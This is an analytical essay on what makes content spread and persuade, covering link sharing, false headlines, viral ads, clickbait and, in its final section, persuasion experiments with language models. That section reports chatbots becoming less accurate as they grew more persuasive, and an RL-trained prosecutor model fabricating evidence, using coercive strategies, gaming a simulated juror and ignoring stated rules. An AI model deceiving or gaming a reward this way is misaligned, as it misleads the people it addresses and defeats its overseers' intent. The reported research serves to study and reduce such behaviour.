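Users more often shared links without clicking on them when the content was politically extreme or matched their own politics. Partisans on both sides also did this more often than neutral users. This fits the idea that people share political links to show where they stand, which they can do after reading only the headline.

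The rate may be lower for ordinary links. According to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, a university account of the research, the team analysed only links with more than 2,395 shares. Smaller counts were less reliable because Facebook had added random noise to the data to protect privacy. Links that people can share without reading are probably overrepresented among links this popular. Some people may also have read an article elsewhere before sharing it on Facebook.

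Even so, a second route from headline to share changes the formula. Let V be the number of people who see each shared link, and d the average number of times each of them shares it without opening it. Then

R = E × K × C × T + V × d

The second term contains neither K nor C. Suppose an article has an R of 0.8, and three-quarters of its shares come from people who haven't opened it. Readers then contribute 0.2 of that R, and the headline alone contributes 0.6.

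| Version | Shares after reading | Shares from the headline alone | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| K and C both halved | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| no article behind the headline | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| no article, headline 40% more shareable | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under the original product, halving both K and C would lower R by 75%, and removing the article would reduce R to zero. With the second route, the losses are only 19% and 25%, and a somewhat more shareable headline would more than make up for removing the article. So even a product optimiser has little reason to improve the text if most people share it without opening it, and no reason if everyone does.

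People who share a link without clicking may still believe its headline, so accuracy could matter if they judged headlines carefully. Conservatives made 77% of the shares of the 2,969 false links in the data, and liberals made 14%. But conservative sites produced most of these links, so the figures reflect which false stories were available as well as how users judged them.

### Knowing that a headline is false

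Surveys suggest that people often recognise false headlines and are willing to share them anyway. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed about a thousand Americans true and false political headlines, and asked some whether each was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it.

| | Judged accurate | Would consider sharing |
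|---|---|---|
| True headlines compared with false ones | +56 points | +6 points |
| Headlines that suit the person's politics compared with those that don't | +10 points | +19 points |

Whether a headline was true made a large difference to whether people judged it accurate, but little difference to whether they were willing to share it. Politics had more influence on sharing. One false headline claimed that police had arrested more than 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51% would consider sharing it. For such headlines, T isn't limited to people who believe the claim, so a low C does little to stop the spread.

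*Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared 993 people's stated willingness to share 68 headlines with how often those headlines were actually shared on Twitter. The two correlated at about 0.45, so survey answers are a fair guide to which headlines people share, though not to what any particular person will do.

In that comparison, false headlines got fewer shares than true ones both in the surveys and on Twitter, which complicates the case against sharers. The correlation between falsehood and sharing on Twitter was −0.34, so truth accounted for only about 12% of the variation in sharing. The researchers also chose roughly equal numbers of true and false headlines, so the figures don't show how the two kinds compare on Twitter as a whole. The instructions in one survey mentioned a fact-checking site, which may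 have made people more careful than usual.

Mosleh and colleagues also found that headlines with moral words got fewer shares, and that words that were both moral and emotional had no clear effect. This is evidence against the prediction about moral outrage, although 68 headlines are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Pennycook and colleagues attribute most of the gap to inattention, since people who care about accuracy may not think about it while scrolling. In their experiments, asking people to judge the accuracy of one headline made them more selective about what they shared afterwards. Jon Roozenbeek, Alexandra Freeman and Sander van der Linden (2021) repeated an earlier version of this experiment with headlines about Covid-19. They found no effect among their first 701 participants and a small one after expanding the sample to 1,583. A 2023 study in 16 countries, co-written by Pennycook,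 found that such prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share. The prompts therefore seem to work, but their effect may be small, so other causes, such as the wish to support one's own side, may also contribute to the gap.

How a platform optimising for shares would treat false stories depends on why people share them. If people share them through inattention, the platform could reduce false sharing with reminders about accuracy and lose few other shares. If people knowingly share them to support their side, protecting accuracy would lose the platform more shares, so it has less reason to do so.

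### Why disputed cases spread

People also share items to attack them. *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that a cause's worst examples are the ones that spread, because they are controversial. He compares two groups that campaign against factory farming. Vegan Outreach makes a reasonable case that most people would accept, but few people have heard of the group. PETA is famous for offensive stunts, such as an offer to pay poor families' water bills if they gave up meat. These stunts get attention but also make people angry with PETA.

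Alexander proposes two mechanisms. One is that both sides of a dispute pass the item on, supporters to defend it and opponents to condemn it. On Tumblr, a blogging site, users could reply to a post only by reposting all of it to their own followers, so every objection also spread the original. The other is signalling. Defending a doubtful case shows more commitment to one's side than condemning a proven injustice, which anybody would do.

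Suppose two stories, one of them disputed, each start with 1,000 readers, and each share brings in five more. If readers share the disputed story more often, whether or not it convinces them, it can spread further without convincing more people.

| | Agreed case | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| Readers convinced | 90% | 50% |
| Readers who share it | 2% | 10% |
| R | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total readers | 1,111 | 2,000 |
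| Total shares | 22 | 200 |
| Total convinced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total unconvinced | 111 | 1,000 |

The disputed case gets nine times as many shares as the agreed case and convinces the same number of people, but it also leaves nine times as many unconvinced, some of them now hostile. Optimising for shares would select the disputed case, and so would optimising the product, because belief counts in the product only through the shares it produces. Only optimising for belief would select the agreed case.

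Alexander's main example is a pair of police killings of unarmed black men in 2014. Among white Americans with an opinion, 63% sided with Eric Garner, whom police choked in New York, while 73% sided with the officer who shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Garner died a month before Brown, but the Ferguson case dominated public debate for months. Over that period, the share of white Americans confident that their local police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52%. Alexander suggests that the campaign provoked this reaction.

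The polls can't establish that because they have no comparison group, and as he acknowledges, people may have thought better of their own police after seeing events in Ferguson. The protests there also gave journalists more to report, whatever people thought of the shooting. The claim that disputed examples persuade less does resemble the fall in persuasiveness that researchers later measured among widely viewed advertisements.

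His statement that "only controversial things get spread" is too strong. Awe, practical value and a positive tone all helped articles onto the *New York Times* list, and none of these requires controversy. Controversy is probably most useful to political causes, where sharing shows which side a person is on.

If the signalling mechanism works as Alexander describes, supporters of a cause would favour cases with doubtful facts over well-documented ones, and more of the doubtful cases would later prove false. An optimiser that chose among existing stories by share count could therefore spread more falsehoods without changing any of the stories.

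## Do the factors rise together? Measurements from 2014 to 2022

Optimisers of clicks, time, belief and shares will all add a feature that raises all four factors, so their content will look much the same. Their content will differ when a feature raises one factor but lowers another. The difference between rewarding one factor and rewarding the product therefore depends on how the factors vary together.

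Suppose a platform picks the items with the highest exposure from a large collection. Plot ln K, ln C and ln T against ln E for the whole collection, and call the slopes b_K, b_C and b_T. A b_C of −0.5 means that an item with 1% more exposure has about 0.5% less conversion on average. If the selected items exceed the average ln E by an amount Δ, their average ln R exceeds the collection's by

Δ × (1 + b_K + b_C + b_T)

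This is the log-additive rule applied to a whole collection. Choosing by exposure alone raises R unless the three slopes sum to less than −1. For example, items with double the exposure have an R about 41% higher if the slopes sum to −0.5, and about 13% lower if they sum to −1.2.

An editor who changes an item needs experiments, because a correlation across finished items can hide a trade-off. For example, E and C might each be proportional to the hours spent on them. A small publisher spends five hours on each, and a large one spends 18 on exposure and 12 on conversion. The large publisher's article has more of both, so a platform that selects articles by clicks can rely on the correlation to get more convincing ones too. But neither publisher can spend another hour on exposure without taking it from conversion.

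### Disgust in urban legends

An urban legend spreads only if people choose to hear it, remember it and choose to retell it. In *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, Eriksson and Coultas (2014) treat these as three separate phases, each of which can help or hinder a story's spread. Stubbersfield (2022) points out that in 1947 Allport and Postman described similar steps in the spread of rumours. Choosing to hear a story belongs to E, while remembering and retelling it belong to T. Belief is not a separate phase, and people often retell legends they don't believe.

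Experimenters had typically tested what helps a story in only one phase of its spread. Eriksson and Coultas wrote more and less disgusting versions of stories based on urban legends and sent them along chains of people. In one experiment, each person had to reproduce the story from memory, so only memory could affect what survived. In another, people chose what to read and what to pass on. In both experiments, the more disgusting versions survived better down the chain.

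Adding disgust therefore serves several objectives, including attracting listeners and getting retellings. These experiments give a storyteller no reason to avoid inventing a disgusting detail, since the only factor likely to suffer is C, which the chains didn't measure.

Survival in the second experiment depended on both choices, so it measures the product better than it measures either factor. For instance, the stories could have survived mainly because disgust made people choose to read them. The memory result also matters less online than in conversation, because people can share a link without remembering its contents.

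### What health readers opened and shared

The factors align less closely among real readers. In the doctoral dissertation *Attractability and Virality*, Kim (2014) compared how often people opened *New York Times* health articles with how often they shared them. Kim collected this data automatically and combined it with a content analysis and a survey in which people rated the articles.

Readers opened and shared health news articles more when the articles were useful or had a positive tone. Controversial, emotionally evocative and familiar content was also associated with more opening, but not with more sharing overall. Optimising for clicks would therefore select more controversial articles than optimising for shares, though both would select useful ones.

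Total shares rise with the number of readers. A feature associated with more opens but no more total shares may therefore be associated with fewer shares per reader, which would be a trade-off between E and T.

The results also depended on how people shared. Usefulness and novelty were more strongly associated with e-mailing, while emotion, familiarity and the use of individual cases as examples mattered more on social media. Berger and Milkman's list of most e-mailed articles, where practical value did nearly as well as anger, might have looked different if they had counted social media posts.

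The agreement between opening and sharing may come partly from the newspaper's website. Articles that stayed longer on its lists of popular stories were opened and shared more afterwards, and this effect was stronger for articles with the features readers already favoured. A popularity list can therefore turn a small advantage in one factor into a larger advantage in both.

Kim's finding about positive tone conflicts with the Upworthy tests, in which headlines with negative words got more clicks. The Upworthy tests compared headlines for the same article, whereas Kim compared different articles, so the positive health stories may have had more appealing subjects. Readers may also want good news about their health more than about other subjects.

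### Viral advertisements and persuasion

Neither of these studies measured whether people came to believe anything. *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads* (Tucker, 2014) measured intention to buy, which in advertising is the usual substitute for belief. Tucker obtained the total views of 396 video advertisements for consumer goods from 2010, then surveyed online workers to measure how persuasive each one was.

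About 60 people took part in the test of each advertisement. A random half watched it, and the other half watched an unrelated advertisement from the same collection. Everyone then said how likely they were to buy the product in the first advertisement. Across 24,367 responses, watching the product's advertisement raised the proportion who said they were likely or very likely to buy it by 6.6 percentage points.

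Tucker randomised who saw which advertisement, so she could attribute this increase to the advertisements. Her results show what someone would get by choosing among these advertisements by view count. But she didn't randomise the number of views, so she couldn't establish that making an advertisement more viral makes it less persuasive. Advertisements with many views may also have differed from the others in budget, product or style.

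Her measure of persuasion is fairly close to C, since she excluded people who didn't watch to the end. But the viewers had not chosen to watch, and people who get an advertisement from a friend may respond differently. Total views also depend on exposure, sharing and whatever promotion the advertiser paid for, so they don't measure a single factor.

Widely viewed advertisements were less persuasive. Tucker's coefficients convert roughly to a 7.7-point rise in purchase intention from watching an advertisement in the less viewed half, and a 5.5-point rise from watching one in the more viewed half. She found that advertisements were on average 10% less persuasive for every million views they had received. Each group had about 30 people, so the standard error for a single advertisement would be about 13 points, twice the average effect. The data can therefore show a pattern across hundreds of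 advertisements, but not which individual advertisements were persuasive.

The pattern remained when Tucker excluded people who had seen or heard of the advertisement before, so boredom with familiar advertisements doesn't explain it. She also repeated the analysis using only views of copies that the advertiser had not posted, which are a better sign of voluntary sharing. The relationship was again negative, but the evidence for it was weaker.

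### Where total persuasion peaks

An advertisement that persuades a smaller fraction of its viewers can still persuade more people. If persuasiveness falls by 10% of its starting value with each million views, and V is the number of views in millions, total persuasion is proportional to

V × (1 − 0.1V)

The product of views and persuasiveness peaks at five million views, where the advertisement is half as persuasive as it was at the start. Tucker's own projection of the peak is lower, at three to four million views, which only 6% of the campaigns reached.

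Tucker's projection comes from a probit model, which converts a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. About 59% of her respondents intended to buy, and the curve is almost straight near that value, so its shape can't account for much of the difference. The rate of decline probably accounts for more of it. If persuasiveness falls in a straight line, the product of views and persuasiveness peaks at three to four million views only when the decline per million views is 12.5% to 17% of the starting value. The 10% is presumably a rounded average, although Tucker doesn't report the coefficients that would confirm this.

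She reports a straight-line regression in which the effect starts at 7.4 points and falls by 1.5 points, or 21% of the starting value, per million views. This decline implies an even earlier peak.

| How persuasiveness changes with views | Views at which total persuasion peaks |
|---|---|
| falls by 10% of its starting value per million | 5 million |
| falls by 10% of its current value per million | 9.5 million |
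| Tucker's probit projection | 3 to 4 million |
| Tucker's straight-line regression | 2.4 million |
| Tucker's main model, based on the logarithm of views | billions |

The regression's slope is so uncertain that total persuasion could peak anywhere from about 1.3 million to more than 30 million views. In the main model, each doubling of views lowers persuasiveness by the same small amount, so total persuasion keeps rising far beyond the 38 million views of the most popular advertisement. There is reasonably good evidence that popular advertisements persuade less, but poor evidence for a peak at three to four million views.

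For a typical advertisement in the main model, 1% more views goes with about 0.08% less persuasiveness, a slope of −0.08. Total persuasion would fall as views rose only if the slope were below −1. Someone who chose among these advertisements by views alone would get slightly less persuasive ones but would still persuade many more people.

### Comments, humour and outrage

Tucker looked for advertisements that avoided the trade-off between views and persuasiveness. Among advertisements with the same number of views, those with more comments were more persuasive. When comments rose in proportion to views, persuasiveness fell only about a quarter as fast as when views rose alone.

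She also checked whether any of the top five comments mentioned the product by name, which was true of 41% of campaigns. Views and persuasiveness had no clear relationship in those campaigns, but a clear negative one in the others. The difference between these two results is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The same problem affects her comparisons of more and less funny, outrageous and visually appealing advertisements.

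A joint model of views, comments and purchase intention provides better evidence because it uses all the advertisements at once. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-point increase on the ten-point scales respondents used to rate the advertisements. The figures for persuasiveness are approximate percentages of the average effect.

| One point more | Views | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
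| funny | +1.3% | +8% |
| outrageous | +1.6% | −20% |
| visually appealing | no clear change | +41% |

An advertiser maximising views would make advertisements funnier and more outrageous. One maximising total persuasion would keep the humour but drop the outrage, because outrage multiplies views by 1.016 and persuasiveness by 0.80, for a product of about 0.82. The evidence for humour's effect on both views and persuasiveness is only borderline.

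Outrage seems to be only a small part of why popular advertisements persuade less, although Tucker suggests it as the explanation. A five-point difference in outrageousness changes views by only about 8%, while advertisements in her data ranged from 57 views to 38 million. The negative relationship between views and persuasiveness was also about as strong after controlling for all three ratings, so something else about widely viewed advertisements must have made them less persuasive.

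In *The Tension between Viral Communications and Traditional Advertising*, slides on this research, Tucker still gives managers fairly firm advice, including a warning that the trade-off is particularly bad for provocative advertisements. She also acknowledges that she took the advertisements' designs as given. An experiment would have to vary how outrageous the same advertisement is and measure both sharing and persuasion.

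### Does clickbait reduce sharing?

News publishers may face a similar trade-off between clicks and shares. A headline that withholds the main point can win a click, but readers who feel manipulated may not want to share the article. Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022), in *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, tested this idea with an experiment and data on Twitter shares of 19,386 articles from 27 online publishers. Clickbait articles received far fewer shares on average than other articles, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the articles.

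The experiment suggests an explanation, since people often saw clickbait as manipulative and thought less of the publisher as a result. New Neuromarketing's *You Won't Believe This!*, a summary for marketers, adds that this lower opinion made people less willing to share. It also reports that the information clickbait leaves out has a separate effect, consistent with the theory that curiosity encourages sharing. On this account, curiosity increases sharing, but the loss of trust usually reduces it more.

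Emotional headlines were shared more in the same experiment, and clickbait headlines were not much more emotional than others. Going by this experiment, a publisher could use emotion to attract readers without losing shares, but withholding the main point is riskier.

Facebook data complicate this conclusion. Jung, Stieglitz and colleagues (2022), in *Click me…!*, collected 4,410 posts that ten British and American news organisations published in one week of 2017. They counted several clickbait features in the linked article's headline and in the publisher's text above it, and estimated how each feature changed the number of shares.

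| Feature | Shares when it is in the headline | Shares when it is in the post text |
|---|---|---|
| unusual punctuation, such as "!!!" or an ellipsis | × 2.43 | × 0.64 |
| stock clickbait phrases | × 0.74 | × 1.51 |
| typical clickbait words, such as "video" or "reason" | × 0.78 | × 1.27 |
| each question mark | × 0.67 | × 0.45 |
| words one letter longer on average | × 0.69 | × 1.06 |

These multipliers come from the paper's tables. The percentages in its text are different because they are logarithmic coefficients written as if they were percentages. For example, the text gives an 89% increase for unusual punctuation in headlines instead of 143%.

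Stock phrases in headlines were associated with 26% fewer shares, which agrees with Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn. But the same phrases in the post text were associated with 51% more shares. Unusual punctuation showed the opposite pattern, with more shares when it was in the headline and fewer when it was in the post text. "Clickbait" is evidently too broad a category to predict shares. Readers may accept an excited introduction from the person running a Facebook page but resent the same words in a headline.

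The Facebook estimates also have problems. The researchers' list of stock phrases included "best", so they counted an ordinary *Guardian* headline about "the best UK deals" as containing one. Only 196 headlines had unusual punctuation. The median post had 48 shares and the most shared had 230,316, so a few hits could have strongly influenced the result.

Both studies used share totals, and neither measured clicks on the same articles. Jung and colleagues note that click data are hard to obtain. Neither dataset can therefore show whether the same headline won more clicks but fewer shares per reader, which would be the strongest evidence that clickbait raises E and lowers T.

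Question headlines seem to get fewer clicks and fewer shares. They lost more often in Upworthy's click tests, and on Facebook each question mark was associated with a third fewer shares. Short words seem to help with both, since simple headlines got more clicks at the *Washington Post* and headlines with shorter words got more shares on Facebook. These comparisons combine different publishers and years, but they suggest that optimising for clicks would favour some of the same wording as optimising for shares.

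### Making the product part of the story

Tucker studied advertisements that companies happened to make, and better ones might avoid the trade-off. Akpinar and Berger (2017), in *Valuable Virality*, argue that an advertisement can do this if the product is essential to its emotional part. They cite Evian's "Roller Babies", which had more than 55 million views but little effect on sales. In many such advertisements, the story would work equally well for another brand.

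They first examined 240 online advertisements released in June 2013. Raters scored each one from informative to emotional on a seven-point scale, and separately scored how integral the brand was to the story. Each additional point towards the emotional end was associated with about 28% more shares, after controlling for humour, celebrities, the size of the brand's following and other differences.

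Emotional advertisements tended not to make the brand integral. Only 20% did so to a high degree, and these were not shared less. The negative relationship that Tucker found might therefore reflect how companies usually write emotional advertisements. Akpinar and Berger's data can't confirm this, because they didn't measure how persuasive the 240 advertisements were.

The experiments used invented brands. One video showed foam filling the streets of a city, and another showed a giant slide catapulting people into a lake. The researchers removed the original branding and presented each video as an advertisement for soap to some participants and for swimwear to others. Foam suits soap and the lake suits swimwear, so the same video could have an integral product or an unrelated one. Other participants saw an informative advertisement that described the product.

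In the main version of this experiment, 140 students rated the brand, watched one advertisement and then started an online chat with somebody they believed was another participant. They could open with just an introduction or also share a link to the advertisement. Afterwards they rated the brand again. In an earlier experiment, 131 students watched advertisements for soap and said how likely they were to buy it.

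| | Emotional, product integral | Emotional, product unrelated | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared the link | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| Change in brand rating (seven-point scale) | +0.96 | +0.01 | +0.66 |
| Likelihood of buying, earlier experiment (out of 7) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Emotional videos were shared more whether or not the product fitted the story, but they improved people's opinion of the brand only when the product fitted. A third experiment, with 149 students, had similar results. About half of the students' thoughts about the brand were positive after an informative advertisement or an emotional one with a product integral to the story, compared with 28% after an emotional advertisement with an unrelated product.

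Someone optimising only for shares would have almost no reason to prefer a version shared by 70% of people to one shared by 68%. If most emotional stories have nothing to do with the product, as the 2013 advertisements suggest, they would usually choose an unrelated story. Multiplying the proportion who shared by the improvement in brand rating gives a rough combined score of 0.67 for the integral version, 0.32 for the informative one and nearly zero for the unrelated one. Someone optimising for the combined score would therefore put the product in the story, apparently without losing any shares.

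An integral product did not appear to reduce sharing, but with about 47 students in each group, the data are compatible with a reduction of as much as 17 percentage points. The people whose opinions changed were those who first watched the advertisement. Nobody measured whether the recipients opened the link or thought better of the brand.

The experiments also used products that suit dramatic videos. It is easier to work soap into a story about foam than to work a savings account into an exciting story. The brands were fictitious, so participants had no existing opinions of them, and a good advertisement may have changed their ratings more easily than it would for a familiar brand.

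Even so, swapping the products tests cause and effect better than comparing finished advertisements, because the video stays the same. It shows that the features that make people share an item can differ from those that change their minds, and that one item can have both. Tucker's result about comments fits this explanation, because viewers are more likely to mention a product that matters to the story, though her evidence on that point was weak.

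### Which factors have been measured together

The four factors form six pairs, and these studies cover only some of them.

| Pair | Measurements on the same material | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| E and T | Kim's health articles, Eriksson and Coultas's legends | how much of the extra sharing comes from having more readers |
| C and T | Akpinar and Berger's advertisements, Pennycook and colleagues' headlines | whether recipients respond like the people who shared |
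| E and C | Tucker's advertisements, with total views in place of E | whether exposure, sharing or paid promotion accounts for the relationship |
| E and K | YouTube's ranking, without published figures | how quickly retention falls as clicks rise |
| K and C | none of the studies described here | whether wording that holds readers also convinces them |
| K and T | none of the studies described here | whether people who finish an item share it more |

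Retention is missing from most of this research for practical reasons. Researchers who measure persuasion usually make people read or watch the whole item, which removes any differences in K. Websites can record when readers leave, but they usually don't collect data on what those readers believe.

The newer chatbot experiments by Irvine and colleagues and by De Freitas and colleagues don't fill these gaps. Each team measured two outcomes, but both concerned ways of keeping a user.

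The missing measurements could change the conclusion about optimising for clicks. Suppose Tucker's slope of −0.08 applied to exposure as well as to total views, and sharing per believer stayed the same. Choosing items by clicks would then lower R only if retention fell by more than 0.92% for each 1% rise in exposure. A misleading thumbnail could easily cause a fall that steep if viewers abandon the video within seconds, whereas a clearer headline might not lower retention at all.

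## Optimising for belief change: persuasion by language models

A reward for conversion (C) alone counts only readers who stay to the end, so the text doesn't have to attract clicks, hold bored visitors or give anyone a reason to share it. The optimiser can focus entirely on argument. We should expect the text to answer the reader's objections, adapt to what the reader cares about, and make many claims, since any one of them may persuade the reader.

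How far it keeps to the truth should depend on what the reader can check. Suppose an invented claim moves the reader's belief by f points if the reader accepts it, and costs L points if the reader catches it, which happens with probability q. On average the invention is worth

(1 − q) × f − q × L

which is above zero when q is below f/(f + L). If f is 2 and L is 10, inventing a claim pays as long as the reader catches fewer than one invention in six.

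A true claim is still the better choice if it persuades the reader just as much as a false one, because it carries no risk. The optimiser will therefore probably invent claims mainly when it has run out of true ones, or when finding them takes more work than inventing false ones. This is most likely when there is little evidence and the reader is hard to convince.

### What made chatbots more persuasive

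*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as persuaders. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked for two to ten turns with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. It measures how far opinion moved on average, which isn't quite C.

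A language model extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Another model, with web search, rated the accuracy of each claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

In each conversation the model followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from earlier research on political persuasion, appealing to the reader's moral values and drawing out the reader's views before arguing, shifted opinion less than the basic prompt.

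The team also tried two kinds of training. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which added only 0.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The second worked like the scoring model on Chai. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reader's opinion would move. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to two open models from Meta. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

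Whatever made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

The other two parts of the predicted signature are less clear. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, as we would expect if answering objections helps. But a conversation can also include more claims, so answering objections may explain only part of the difference. Giving the model personal information to adapt to, such as the participant's initial opinion, age or party, added only about 0.4 points.

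### Why accuracy fell

Most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| prompt to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
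| imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| telling a model to use invented information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last two rows suggest that falsehood contributed little to persuasion. Imitation made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, and a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to provide facts. The second comparison is a weak test because the instruction to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

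Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making so many claims. In the most persuasive conditions, models shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. The share of inaccurate claims rose from 16% to 30%, so each conversation contained roughly 15 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with 5 and 1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes this case, in which the reward omits something that takes effort to provide. Accuracy stayed far above its minimum, though. The optimisation was mild, since it only chose among prompts and drafts, and the models retained most of what they had learned in their original training.

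### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. It used similar ratings and gave the models the prompt that had worked best in 2025. The groups included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and these debaters chose the ten policy issues. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

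| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how it would have responded at any point in their own conversations. They then made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

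The study also reports a measure closer to C. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. However, the number of claims also predicted which human groups were most persuasive, and after the researchers controlled for it, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

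Readers were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Readers also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In the formula above, q was close to zero, so these readers gave a persuader almost no reason to be accurate. The AI's accuracy therefore depended on the model and its developer. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

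### Training a prosecutor

Choosing the best of several drafts does not change the model that writes them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) applied much stronger optimisation pressure by training the writing model itself with reinforcement learning.

They built a game from the records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns in which to argue for conviction, and the juror gave a probability of conviction after each. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

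final probability − starting probability

Because the evidence was on a list, a third role, that of auditor, could compare the prosecutor's claims with it and count the inventions.

With a stubborn juror, whose initial belief in guilt was 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the four-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the eight-billion-parameter one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the juror ended up nearly certain of guilt on average. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

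Models trained against jurors who were harder to persuade made up more information, as the formula predicts for a persuader who needs more than the evidence can supply. The four-billion-parameter model used false information in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, who started at 0.5, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. The trained models also made up more information when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained on.

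Prosecutors were also rewarded for true arguments. Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' methods into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 dishonest or coercive. They then measured how each was associated with the juror's final belief in 8,800 games, controlling for case strength, model and prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change its belief had some of the strongest associations, but logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts. The reward measured only the size of the shift, so training could favour whichever effective strategy was easiest to find. That could be fabrication, since a prosecutor can always invent another witness but has to base logical appeals on the listed evidence.

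One of the favoured strategies suggests that the models were partly exploiting the simulated juror. Trained prosecutors wrote lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which refers directly to the measure that determined their reward. A human juror would probably find this odd, so the size of the increase in persuasion may not carry over to people. However, the 2026 experiments suggest that people wouldn't notice what the models invented either.

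### Error or deceit?

An invented claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is untrue. One of the Old Bailey cases concerned the killing of Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804. The model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, which the listed evidence didn't support. The researchers tested whether models recognised such inventions by showing them the evidence and asking whether each claim about the case was true.

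Models accepted the same inventions as true more often as training progressed. At least some of the fabrication was therefore error, and training made the errors harder for models to recognise. Models also made more mistakes when questioned during the trial than when questioned separately. Wei and colleagues interpret this as confusion under pressure. Another possible explanation is that a model still playing the prosecutor was defending its case, despite the question's instruction to answer truthfully.

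Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting fabricated claims but left their reward for using dishonest and coercive strategies unchanged, and they used those strategies about as often as before. This suggests that the models didn't fabricate claims mainly because they failed to recognise them as false.

### Which safeguards worked

Telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable helped slightly before training. First teaching it to imitate honest examples also helped, and cut the smaller model's use of bad strategies by 45% when the examples came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Both effects largely wore off once the model trained for belief shift alone. A model might correctly note in its written reasoning which strategies the instructions prohibited, then use them anyway.

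Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each dishonest or coercive strategy that appeared in a game, so a strategy increased the reward only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 0.3. The table gives results for the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, in that order, after 200 training steps. Both versions also had the instructions about acceptable strategies.

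| Safeguard | Dishonest or coercive strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| penalty | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| penalty after honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

The combination gave the best trade-off and brought these small models to about the level of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But the more honest models shifted beliefs less. Without a penalty, belief shift had risen by roughly 75% in the smaller model and 130% in the larger.

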